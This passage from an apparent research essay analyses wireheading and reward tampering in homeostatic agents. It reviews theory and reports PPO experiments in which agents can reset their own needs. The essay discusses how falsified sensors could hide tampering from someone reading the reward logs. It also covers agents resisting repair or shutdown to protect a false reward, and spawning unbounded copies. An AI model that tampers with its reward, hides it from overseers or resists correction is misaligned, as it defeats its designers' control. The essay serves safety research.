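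Whether an act counts as tampering depends on what the designer intended. Turning a camera changes what it shows, but a designer normally expects that. Holding a picture in front of the camera breaks the intended relationship between the image and the task, even though the camera still works. Everitt and colleagues also stress that their causal diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, so they say only that a standard agent may have reason to tamper.

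Majha and colleagues classify wireheading more finely, by six possible targets. The table below pairs each target with its nearest equivalent in the battery robot.

| Target | What the wireheading agent changes | Nearest equivalent for the battery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The reward itself | Writes a high reward into memory and bypasses the drive |
| Reward function | The rule that assigns rewards | Lowers the set-point from 1.0 to 0.4 |
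| Observation signal | The observations it receives | Overwrites the gauge's output with 1.0 |
| Observation mapping | The way states produce observations | Recalibrates the gauge so that every charge reads 1.0 |
| Belief | Its stored estimate of the world | Edits the estimate of how much charge a dock supplies |
| Belief update | The rule that revises beliefs | Stops the software from correcting that estimate |

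Majha and colleagues tested the first four targets by extending AIXIjs, on grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 squares, with a special tile for each kind of change. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently took the opportunity to make the change, but agents with limited computing power sometimes missed it. An agent has no incentive to alter its observations if its reward depends directly on the true state of the world, but Majha and colleagues point out that real reward functions have to rely on observations.

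Their simulations did not cover the two belief targets. Basing reward on the agent's own model of the world does not guarantee that the agent won't wirehead. It may remove a cleaning robot's incentive to close its eyes, because closing them does not make the robot believe that the floor is clean. But Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show that some reward rules of this type directly favour self-delusion.

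#### Where the interoceptive routes fit

Sensor falsification fits both schemes well. In Everitt and colleagues' scheme, it is input tampering. In Majha and colleagues' scheme, it targets the observation signal if the robot overwrites the reading, or the observation mapping if the robot recalibrates the gauge.

A set-point shift is harder to classify. The set-point is part of the reward rule, so changing it looks like reward-function tampering. But the reward-function tampering that Majha and colleagues simulated gives every state the maximum reward, whereas a robot whose battery set-point has been shifted to 0.4 still has to keep its charge near 0.4. Some designers also intend set-points to move in anticipation of future needs, and Everitt and colleagues' scheme would not class such a change as tampering. Majha and colleagues concede a related flaw in their own definition of tampering, which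 may wrongly include desirable cases where an agent corrects a human mistake.

Artificial satiation can be either input tampering or gaming. Holding a charged cell against the gauge is input tampering, like holding a picture in front of a camera. A robot that collects credit at the dead dock has changed neither its gauge nor its reward software. It has found a situation that the software overvalues, which Everitt and colleagues call gaming and exclude from reward tampering. If the robot instead edited the estimate that produces the credit, it would be tampering with a belief.

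Writing a reward directly into memory matches none of the three interoceptive routes, because it skips the needs altogether. The cap on total reward also does not apply, because Metoyer's proof depends on the reward always coming from the drive formula, whatever the agent does to its needs. An agent that can overwrite the formula's result, or replace the formula itself, could give itself a reward of 10¹⁶, like the agent in AIXIjs.

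Writers disagree about which of these acts count as wireheading. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves the term for direct tampering with the reward signal, which would exclude all three forms of interoceptive tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for any interference with how rewards are computed or observed. That definition includes sensor falsification, set-point shifts and the charged cell, but not the dead dock.

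### How the two kinds of agent behave after tampering

The next table compares an ordinary reward maximiser that uses a delusion box with a self-regulating agent that falsifies a sensor or shifts a set-point. It assumes a drive-reduction reward that counts every change in the computed drive.

| | Reward maximiser with a delusion box | Self-regulating agent that tampers |
|---|---|---|
| What it alters | The reward it observes | The reading of a need, or its set-point |
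| Is the gain capped? | At 1 per step, but the total grows with the length of the run | Yes, the total cannot exceed the starting drive |
| What it does once satisfied | Keeps the box running, because every further step pays again | Gains nothing more from that need, but loses reward if the tampering fails |
| What information it loses | None, if it replaces only the reward | The true level of the need, if it plans with the falsified sensor |
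| What an observer would see | Reward stuck at its maximum | Needs on target and reward near zero |

Tampering may be harder to detect in the self-regulating agent than in a standard one. A reward log that shows the maximum at every step is suspicious when the task is not progressing. The battery robot's log shows one reward of 0.36 followed by zeros, much like the log of a robot that has just recharged. Over time, a robot with an accurate gauge would also log small negative rewards as its charge drops between visits to the dock, while a gauge stuck at 1.0 would produce none. But if the robot falsified the gauge only when the reading ran low, its log would show these negative rewards too, and the observer would have to check whether the robot had actually been at a dock.

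A set-point shift leaves the gauge accurate, so anyone who checks it can see that the charge is low. But an observer who sees only the computed drive can't tell that anything is wrong.

### The argument that bounded goals are safer

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. It presents simulated worlds in which the agent loses points for too much food or drink as well as too little, so an agent that maximises everything does badly.

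*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas and forum user Three Laws, 2025) extends the argument. Unlike an agent that maximizes paperclips, one with a target of 100 can stop once it has made them. If it also has other needs, it can't pursue one to an extreme without falling behind on the rest. The post adds that such an agent should expect people to change its set-points, and so should have little reason to resist.

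*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, another forum post, describes homeostatic loops, such as the cycle of hunger and satiety, as one of the brain's main defences against wireheading, because they return pleasure to a baseline. It also argues that an agent has less reason to seek power if its goal is easy to satisfy, especially when a broad range of outcomes counts as good enough.

The figures for drive-reduction rewards support part of this case. Suppose an ordinary agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step without tampering and 1 per step with a delusion box. Permanent use of the box adds 5 to its total discounted reward with a discount factor of 0.9, and 50 with a factor of 0.99. The battery robot gains at most 0.36 with either factor. A one-off penalty of 1 for tampering would deter the robot but not the ordinary agent.

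A goal can be bounded at each moment without limiting the total gain from tampering. The delusion-box agent never receives a reward of more than 1 per step, but it still uses the box. Pihlakas and Three Laws propose a squared penalty that applies at every step the agent is away from its set-point, so the benefit of falsifying a gauge grows with the length of the run. They acknowledge the related problem that some goals are bounded at any one time but unbounded over time, such as a need for novelty that returns every day.

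The practical evidence reveals little about tampering. In the simulated worlds that Pihlakas describes, the agent receives signals about its internal state, but the environment calculates penalties from the actual levels. These worlds test whether an agent overeats or neglects one need in favour of another, not whether it would falsify a sensor. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, a later statement of the same programme, cites the success of homeostasis in organisms and control systems as grounds for confidence. But a thermostat cannot tamper with its own thermometer, so its reliability is weak evidence about an agent that can tamper with its sensors.

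### Objections to the argument

#### A small gain can still be the best one available

An agent chooses by comparing its options, so even a small reward for tampering is enough to motivate it if the alternatives give less. Falsifying the gauge gives the battery robot about 0.10 more reward than a three-step trip to the dock. Dividing all its rewards by a thousand would shrink this advantage but would not change which option is best. A cap on reward helps only when tampering carries some penalty, or when the agent would have to give up a larger reward to do it.

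Metoyer points out that in most earlier research on wireheading, exploiting the reward channel earned the most of the reward that the agent was optimising. But most of his own agents with a free reset failed even though neglecting the task earned less reward than doing it. A bounded reward can therefore remove the incentive to neglect a task without ensuring that a learning algorithm finds the better policy.

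The agent may also try to remove the bound. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* suggests that many people would switch off their own homeostatic loops if they could, to enjoy pleasure without building up tolerance. It calls the brain's protection against wireheading surprisingly successful but only partial. Pihlakas and Three Laws also list changing set-points among their unsolved problems. They want an agent that accepts new targets from people but does not cause the changes itself, and they say the details still need work and testing.

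#### A satisfied agent may build an unsatisfied one

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer able to modify itself has reason to become a maximiser, since that is an easy way to reach its target. A satisficer is an agent that stops once its expected result is good enough. In Armstrong's example, the target is an expected total of nine paperclips, so the agent stops when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser with a bounded reward might instead count its paperclips repeatedly to become a little more certain.

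A commenter on the 2025 post gives a more concrete version, in which an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is lazy, meaning it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Guarding the bin would be too much trouble for this AI, but it could rent a server and run a copy of its own code with the laziness removed. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Giving the original AI other goals wouldn't solve the problem, because it could pursue them while the copy built a fortress around the bin.

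The reply in the same discussion accepts that this could happen and describes homeostasis as necessary for safety but not sufficient. It argues that the copy would still have drawbacks for the original, because a properly designed agent would have several goals, would count the damage its copy did to them, and would bear responsibility for what the copy did. This answer relies on the designer having included the right goals. If the copy's fortress harmed something that none of the agent's needs covered, the agent would have no reason to stop the copy.

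#### A satisfied agent may protect its tampering

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can't tell from its observations whether reward stands for a good outcome in the world or is itself the goal. The agent may conclude that reward is the goal and take control of how it is delivered. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's account of this work, reports their conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Limiting the reward at each step does not remove the motive to take control, because the agent can still try to make the maximum reward more secure.

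The strength of this motive in a self-regulating agent depends on what the agent could do after a repair. Suppose the battery robot has falsified its gauge, and a technician restores the true reading when the charge is 0.2. The robot immediately loses 0.64. If it can falsify the gauge again on the next step, it recovers 0.576 at a discount factor of 0.9, for a net loss of 0.064. If the technician also locks the gauge, the robot has to travel three steps to the dock. Ignoring any drain on the way, it then recovers 0.467, for a net loss of 0.173.

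The robot therefore has more reason to resist the lock than the repair, but in both cases it has little to lose compared with the delusion-box agent, which would lose 5 if it lost the box for good. The robot has much more to gain by defending a false reading if it has no working dock. In that case, locking the gauge makes it lose the full 0.64 under a drive-reduction reward and 6.4 under a level penalty, even if its charge falls no further.

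## Whether an agent that can die would still falsify its readings

Ring and Orseau note that immortal agents have nothing to lose by using a delusion box, the device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. But if the battery robot overwrites its gauge at a charge of 0.4 and stays away from the dock, it will eventually stop and receive no more reward. Real needs might therefore discourage an agent from deceiving itself. This argument does not apply to Metoyer's agent, whose needs are only numbers that can be reset without damage. For a machine with a body, the outcome depends on how soon failure comes, how heavily the agent discounts the future and whether failure would reduce its reward.

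### Vulnerability as a source of motivation

Man and Damasio (2019) argue in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent machine should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation, as living things do. A machine that regulated its own condition might gain a source of motivation similar to feelings and come to care about what it does or thinks.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, object that designers made earlier systems keep arbitrary values in range and called this "homeostatic", although the systems' operation did not depend on those values. They built a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Some of the digits can raise or lower the network's learning rate, and the network accepts or refuses each change after simulating how well it would classify recent images at the new rate. When the researchers swapped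 the digits' labels 500 times per pass through the data, the accuracy of a network with a constant learning rate fell to near chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. With stable labels, the self-regulating network did slightly worse. The experiment shows a benefit of vulnerability, but the network could only accept or refuse a change, so it had no way to falsify anything.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani et al., 2025) defines the terms more formally. A terminal state is one from which the agent can reach no other state. An agent is mortal if its world contains terminal states and nothing resets it after it enters one. Its integrity is its ability to avoid terminal states, and its vulnerability is the extent to which changes to its sensors, actuators or policy make them more likely. By these definitions, a robot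 that falsifies the gauge it plans with makes itself more vulnerable, so a drive to preserve its integrity would discourage it from doing so.

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect mortal agents to seek empowerment too, because an agent with more control over its future has more ways to stay alive. Their measure of empowerment combines how much the agent can influence future states with how accurately it can predict the observations that follow its actions. Including predictive accuracy could favour falsification, because an agent that writes its own readings can predict them perfectly.

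Man and Damasio's abstract does not mention tampering, and Christov-Moore and colleagues do not discuss it. They list ways for a simulation to make sensors unreliable, including wear, noise and loss of calibration, but none of these is something the agent does to itself. The claim that vulnerability discourages self-deception therefore needs a separate test.

### When the threat of failure is enough

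A simple calculation shows when falsifying pays. Suppose a robot earns a reward w for each step on which it is running and its gauge shows a healthy charge. An honest robot also pays an upkeep cost c per step, such as the work it misses while charging, and can continue forever. A falsifying robot skips the upkeep and earns the full w, but breaks down for good after T steps. With discount factor γ, the two totals are

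honest: (w − c) / (1 − γ)

falsifying: w(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

The falsifying robot saves the upkeep and gives up all reward from step T onwards. Its total is higher when

c > w × γᵀ

With w = 1, c = 0.05 and T = 50, the answer depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | w × γᵀ | Honest total | Falsifying total | Does falsifying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 95 | 39.5 | No |
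| 0.9 | 0.005 | 9.5 | 9.95 | Yes |

The two totals are equal at a discount factor of about 0.942. Below that, the robot does better by falsifying its gauge, even if it knows exactly when it will break down.

A longer delay before failure also weakens the deterrent. With the same w and c, falsifying is worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.9 if the robot can run for at least 29 steps without upkeep, and at 0.99 if it can run for at least 299. A bigger battery would let the robot run longer without upkeep, and so make it more inclined to falsify its gauge.

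Delays of this length occur in existing simulations. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents that share food, using a discount factor of 0.99. In one of their environments, a row of five positions, each agent loses 0.003 of energy per step and the run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. An agent that began at its set-point of 0 and never ate would last 334 steps. With the w and c of the worked case, that is long enough to make falsifying the better choice. The agents could move, fetch, eat and pass food, but could not alter a reading, so the experiment did not test whether they would falsify one.

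### Whether the agent can foresee its failure

The calculation assumes that the robot knows it will break down. A robot that learns only from its own experience may not know this, because a fatal breakdown leaves it no chance to learn. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a result of this kind for AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its world is safe. Its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course tends to zero, even if the true chance does not.

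The effect follows from ordinary updating of probabilities. Suppose a robot gives equal odds to the possibility that neglecting its battery is harmless and the possibility that neglect carries a 10% risk of permanent breakdown at each step. The probability of surviving ten steps is 1 in the first case and about 0.35 in the second. A robot that has survived that long should therefore lower its probability for the dangerous case from 50% to about 26%, and after 20 steps to about 11%. Even if neglect is dangerous, the robots that happen to survive will consider the danger less and less likely.

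An agent that never takes the risk does not become overconfident in this way. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay safe or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is harmless and may go on believing that it would die. A robot that starts out believing strongly enough that falsifying its gauge is fatal could likewise avoid doing so indefinitely. It would have to get that belief from something other than its own death, such as its designers, a simulation or the wrecks of other robots.

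Most training avoids this problem by restarting the agent after each failure, so it can learn from earlier attempts. Christov-Moore and colleagues do not count an agent that restarts this way as mortal. An agent that is mortal in their sense has to predict its death from a model of the world. If it has falsified the only measure of its own condition, the model lacks the most important information for that prediction, which is the agent's actual condition.

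### Whether failure costs the agent any reward

Foresight does not deter an agent from falsifying its readings if the agent has no future reward to lose. In the worked case, the robot loses w for every step it misses, but a self-regulating agent may have no such reward. Under a drive-reduction reward, the battery robot can gain nothing more once it has falsified its gauge, so it loses nothing if a breakdown stops its rewards. To change this, the designer could add a reward for each step of useful work, or a penalty for breaking down that the false reading can't hide.

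#### Agents that would rather stop existing

Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent like AIXI, dying has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of zero forever. Death is therefore the best outcome when all other rewards are negative, and the agent takes any action that leads to certain, immediate death. An agent that knows its environment avoids death when the other rewards are positive, because death is then the worst outcome.

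Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not normally change which policy is best in a run that never ends, but it can when the agent can die. An agent that earns 0.6 per step with a discount factor of 0.9 has a future worth 6. Subtracting 1 from each reward leaves it with −0.4 per step and a future worth −4. Death is worth zero both before and after the change, so the agent switches from avoiding death to seeking it. A designer can prevent this by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it along with the others.

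Penalising an agent for the level of a need, instead of rewarding it for reducing the need, creates the same problem. At a charge of 0.4, the battery robot's penalty is 0.36 per step. If it walks three steps to the dock, it accumulates a discounted penalty of about 0.98 on the way, but if it switches itself off immediately, it incurs no penalty. Letting the battery run down is less attractive, because the penalty rises towards 1 per step as the charge falls. If the robot can overwrite its gauge, it can avoid the penalty without switching off, but it then has no reason to prevent a breakdown.

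Martin and colleagues suggest that this preference could serve as a safety device. An agent designed to seek its own death would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They present the idea as tentative and accept that such an agent would also be dangerous, since someone would have to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

Martin and colleagues' description of AIXI's attitude to death depends on how they interpret its probabilities. Some of the programs that AIXI considers as possible worlds stop producing observations, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues treat the shortfall as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match the chance of death, and find it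 equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. Their objection concerns AIXI's beliefs, so it does not affect the arithmetic for a robot whose rewards actually stop when it breaks down.

### Whether someone else keeps the agent running

Damasio says in *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (Nautilus, 2026) that a computer "is not at risk of dying, provided it has electricity". Many machines have an owner who supplies the electricity and repairs the damage. If a technician always revives the falsifying robot as soon as it stops, the robot earns w indefinitely and loses none of it to upkeep. With the figures above and a discount factor of 0.99, its total is 100, compared with 95 for an honest robot.

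At that discount factor, occasional rescue does not change the result. If the technician revives the robot with the same probability after every breakdown, falsifying the gauge is the better choice only if that probability exceeds about 97%. A robot in a well-staffed warehouse might meet this condition, but one on another planet would not, so the argument from vulnerability is weakest where people reliably look after their machines. At a discount factor of 0.9, the robot would falsify its gauge even with no chance of rescue.

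### Tampering with the reward while staying alive

An agent that tries to avoid failure may still falsify its reward. Ring and Orseau examine this in the second half of their paper by making their agents mortal. They store each agent's program in the environment, which can read and rewrite it. An agent effectively dies when the environment replaces its program with one that no longer pursues its goal.

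They first define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 on each step that its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. This agent benefits from learning about its surroundings when it can do so safely. It generally has no use for a delusion box, which gives it no information about threats to its program. But its caution can stop it from learning. Ring and Orseau imagine a world that deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a particular action. Once the agent thinks this likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

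They then compare the survival agent with a mortal reward seeker that has a delusion box, and show that the two behave identically under two special conditions:

- The reward seeker's program can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0.
- The box can replace the reward without hiding any information about the world, including what the true reward would have been.

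The reward seeker does best by setting the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It then receives 1 for as long as its original program runs, and 0 once the simpleton takes over. These rewards are the same as the survival agent's utilities, so the two agents have the same best policy. The argument covers agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave similarly in the end, but do not prove it.

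The second condition matters because an agent that blinds itself cannot watch for danger. The box blinds the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, so using it conflicts with staying alive. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal seeker might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, but it does not become a survival agent, because it learns nothing by merely staying intact.

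The battery robot is in the same position as the reward seeker if it falsifies a gauge used only for reward and plans its charging with another. Suppose that full upkeep reduces reward by 0.05 per step, while charging just enough to keep running reduces it by only 0.02. At a discount factor of 0.99, falsifying the reward gauge and charging this little yields a total of 98, compared with 95 for honest upkeep and 39.5 for falsifying the gauge and neglecting the battery. Mortality therefore deters the robot from neglect here, but not from tampering. At a discount factor of 0.9, neglect is still the best choice, with a total of 9.95 against 9.8 for minimal charging.

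A robot that followed the minimal policy would rarely break down, so its survival would not show that its reward gauge was accurate. The tampering would harm whatever else the designer wanted, such as a reserve of charge for emergencies. The robot would also have a reason to resist being switched off, because that would end its false reward. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They hope that vulnerable agents will accept correction because such agents share priorities with people. A robot that had falsified its reward would still share the need to stay in working order, but its reward would no longer depend on meeting its other needs.

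## An experiment with agents that can reset their own needs

The calculations so far assume an agent that finds the best policy available to it. Metoyer's training runs on two small tasks show that a standard learning algorithm can fall far short of that policy when the agent can reset its own needs.

### Two tasks and three needs

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball behind it. The agent sees only a patch of 7 × 7 squares and has seven actions. One of them, "done", normally does nothing, and the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Key Corridor* lists it as unused in that task.

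The task reward arrives only on success, and it shrinks as the agent takes longer:

task reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / time limit)

Each DoorKey episode in this experiment is limited to 640 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 17 steps receives a reward of about 0.98, and an agent that runs out of time receives nothing. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* describes the task as difficult for classical reinforcement learning because the reward is sparse. An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so it has little to learn from.

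Metoyer added three needs, each tied to something that helps with the task.

| Need | What relieves it in DoorKey | What relieves it in KeyCorridor | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | A view the agent has not yet seen in this episode | The same | 0.1 |
| Grasp | Picking up an object with empty hands | Picking up a key | 1 |
| Open | Any change to the door, including closing it | Opening the locked door | 1 |

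Each need ranges from 0 to 1 and has a set-point of 0. It starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. With the squared-gap drive, picking up the key early lowers the grasp need from 0.5 to 0 and earns a reward of about 0.25, while seeing a new view lowers the explore need from 0.5 to 0.4 and earns about 0.09. The agent observes its need levels and trains on the sum of this reward and the task reward.

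The runs with a reset action used two growth rates, 1/160 and 1/40 per step, so an empty need takes 160 or 40 steps to fill.

### What the reset changes

In the runs with tampering, Metoyer turned "done" into a reset. Pressing it sets all three needs to zero, and under the unchanged reward formula the agent receives a reward equal to its entire drive before the press. Pressing it on the first step gives a reward of 0.75, which is the cap.

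The reset counts as input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' classification. The set-point stays at zero throughout, so the experiment does not cover set-point shifts.

The experiment also cannot separate sensor falsification from artificial satiation. Telling them apart requires a physical condition and a sensor reading that can differ from it, but Metoyer's agent stores only one number per need. Setting that number to zero could represent either route. One could even argue that the reset satisfies the need. The reset counts as tampering because the designer meant the needs to fall only when the agent explored, took the key or opened the door.

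### How the agents learn

The agents learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A PPO policy assigns a probability to every action, and the agent chooses actions at random according to those probabilities. The algorithm then estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than predicted, a score called the advantage. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also removes any benefit from moving far from the old policy in one update, so the policy changes in small steps.

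OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that the agent explores only by sampling actions from its current policy. That policy usually becomes less random during training, because the updates favour rewards the agent has already found. This can trap the agent in a policy that is better than similar policies but far from the best.

Most of Metoyer's runs also normalised the advantages, rescaling them to a common size within each small batch of experience. Some runs left this out, which affected the results. Each run lasted 2 million steps with a discount factor of 0.99. A run counted as solved if the agent's average success rate over the last tenth of training was at least 90%.

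### Almost every agent with a reset failed

Each cell in the table covers 20 training runs. The agents that receive only the task reward have no needs, so their DoorKey results appear once for each growth rate.

| Task | Growth of needs | Normalised? | Solved with reset | Solved without reset | Solved with task reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 | 20 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 | 20 | 0 |
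| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In DoorKey, agents with the reset succeeded in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In KeyCorridor, agents with the reset succeeded in none of 20 runs, while those without it succeeded in all 20. Metoyer had predicted that 6 of the KeyCorridor runs would succeed.

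Agents with resettable needs also did worse than agents with no needs. With normalisation and the slower growth rate, they solved DoorKey in 1 run of 20, while agents that received only the task reward solved it in 11. Agents with the same needs but no reset solved it in all 20. The DoorKey runs without normalisation are uninformative for this comparison because agents with only the task reward never learned the task there.

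The needs helped mainly as hints about the task. Metoyer had expected growing needs to create urgency and speed up learning, but agents whose needs did not grow first solved DoorKey after a median of about 283,000 steps, slightly sooner than the 312,000 for agents whose needs grew at 1/160. The benefit therefore seems to come from the one-off rewards for taking the key and opening the door. Agents with only the explore need solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/640 and in none at 1/160, while agents given a conventional bonus for new views solved it in 17.

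### The reward still favoured solving the task

These failures are surprising because the reward did not make it worthwhile to press the reset and ignore the key. In the real tasks, as on the simplified grid, the best routes that Metoyer found reset the needs once or twice and still reached the goal.

To find these routes, Metoyer searched 200 layouts of each task for the shortest solution and added resets at the start and just before the end. One reset was best on every KeyCorridor layout. In DoorKey, at the slower growth rate, one reset was best on 143 layouts and two were best on the other 57. At the faster rate, two were best on all 200. On every DoorKey layout, the best route earned a total discounted reward of at least 1.462. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the same layouts, they typically earned between 0.694 and 0.723.

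The agents therefore had an incentive to tamper but none to abandon the task. An agent that followed its incentives would press the reset, fetch the key and walk to the goal, losing only a step or two. An analysis of incentives alone would not predict the experiment's result.

The check assumes that the agent knows the whole layout, but the trained agents saw only part of it, so the best policy for their limited view could earn less. However, agents with the same view and no reset solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs, so the limited view alone did not make the task unsolvable.

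### Near-random behaviour and nearly full relief

The agents with a reset picked up the key in 73–92% of DoorKey episodes, so they did not press the reset all the time. But they opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes, and their episodes averaged 607–635 steps, close to the time limit.

Metoyer measured the randomness of the agents' policies by their entropy, which is zero when one action has a probability of 1 and 1.946 when all seven actions are equally likely. At the end of training, the median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings with a reset, and between 0.07 and 1.14 in the matching settings without one.

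The rate of pressing depended on how fast the needs grew. With slow growth, the agents pressed on 6.1% of steps with normalisation and 9.6% without. With fast growth, the figures were 27.0% and 18.9%. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press on 14.3% of steps, or about 91 times in 640 steps, so it means little that every agent pressed more than five times per episode. Metoyer therefore says that PPO failed to learn the task while its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew, and avoids saying that it learned to tamper.

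This behaviour still kept the needs low. In the replays, the drive averaged between 0.018 and 0.043 over an episode, compared with 0.75 at the start. The agents collected 93–96% of the maximum discounted reward they could get from their needs.

A short calculation shows why so little skill was enough. Suppose an agent presses with a probability of 1/7 on each step, and ignore the growth of its needs and any relief from other sources. Its first press earns 0.75, discounted by 0.99 for every step before it. On average this gives

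0.75 × (1/7) / (1 − 0.99 × 6/7) ≈ 0.71

This is 94% of the cap. Better timing could add at most another 0.04. Reaching the goal in 17 steps would add about 0.83, but a near-random agent rarely reaches it.

### Why learning might have failed

Metoyer's explanation, which remains untested, starts from this easy relief. A near-random agent already gets most of the reward available from meeting its needs, so what it learns from the need signal is mostly when to press. Each press also brings an immediate reward, while the goal reward is rare. Normalisation rescales each batch according to the spread of its advantages, so frequent bursts of relief could shrink the advantage assigned to an occasional success.

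The training logs fit parts of this account. After 200,000 steps in the normalised runs, the agents pressed on 25% of steps with slow growth and 71% with fast growth, then settled at the lower rates above. All but 1 of the 80 runs reached the goal, and most did so early, with a median of 27,344 steps before the first success. But of the 77 runs that reached the goal and ended in failure, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before getting worse. The other 70 seem to have reached it by chance without learning from it.

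The part about normalisation is harder to assess. Agents with a reset also failed when Metoyer switched normalisation off, but so did agents with only the task reward. The failure of the agents with a reset could therefore have had another cause, and may not count against this part.

A simpler effect of frequent resets is that they remove most of the rewards that would guide the agent through the task. Under the reward formula, the key earns a reward of about 0.25 if the grasp need has not been reset. At the slow growth rate, an agent that pressed reset 16 steps ago has a grasp need of only 0.1, so the key earns about 0.01. This loss alone should leave the agent about as capable as one with only the task reward. Agents with a reset did much worse than that in the normalised DoorKey runs, so the presses must also have interfered with learning in some other way.

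Related algorithms can also stall when a better reward is available. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which include PPO, in a case where the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre output and then stagnates, because the learning signal fades once the policy is nearly certain of one output. This mechanism does not explain the failure of Metoyer's agents, whose policies stayed almost random.

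An earlier experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) comes closer. Agents rewarded for unpredictable observations explored a maze containing a television whose channel they could change. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the maze's reward consistently after long training. Like the reset, the television gave agents a source of reward that they controlled and that didn't help with the task. But a reward for surprise has no cap, so the television could keep providing it.

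### Charging for each reset

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every press, using DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation. Each row of the table again covers 20 runs.

| Price per press | Solved | Steps spent pressing | Median episode length | Average success over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 | 60% |
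| 1 | 20 | 0% | 22 | 82% |

A penalty of 0.1 for using the reset action restored success at the task in every run, although 7 of the 20 agents still used it at least once per episode. The penalized agents learned more slowly than agents with no reset action, whose success rate averaged 90% over training. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 runs would succeed with this penalty.

On the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for using it exceeds 0.0114, or 0.035 with fast growth. The true thresholds may be higher, because these leave out the explore need and a reset that relieves three needs is worth more than one that relieves two.

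The number of solved runs rose from 3 to 20 when the penalty for pressing increased from 0.01 to 0.1. This range contains both the threshold at which the best policy gives up the reset and the point, at about 0.05, where random pressing starts to lose reward. Over a long episode, an agent that presses on one step in seven incurs a discounted total of about 14.3 times the penalty, while its presses earn 0.71. That total is 0.14 at a penalty of 0.01 and 1.43 at a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer tested no penalties in between, so the results cannot show whether learning recovers when the best policy gives up the reset or only when random pressing starts to lose reward.

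The price was also easy to apply here, because Metoyer knew which action was the tampering and the simulation could charge for every use.

### Farming needs without a reset

An agent can also try to exploit its needs through ordinary actions. In DoorKey, it can repeatedly pick up the key and drop it, relieving the grasp need with each pickup. Metoyer calls this farming. Because the agent really picks up the key and doesn't interfere with the stored needs or the reward software, this is gaming rather than tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms.

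Farming appeared in DoorKey runs that had no reset but did use normalisation, and it became more common as the needs grew faster:

| Growth per step | Runs that farmed |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

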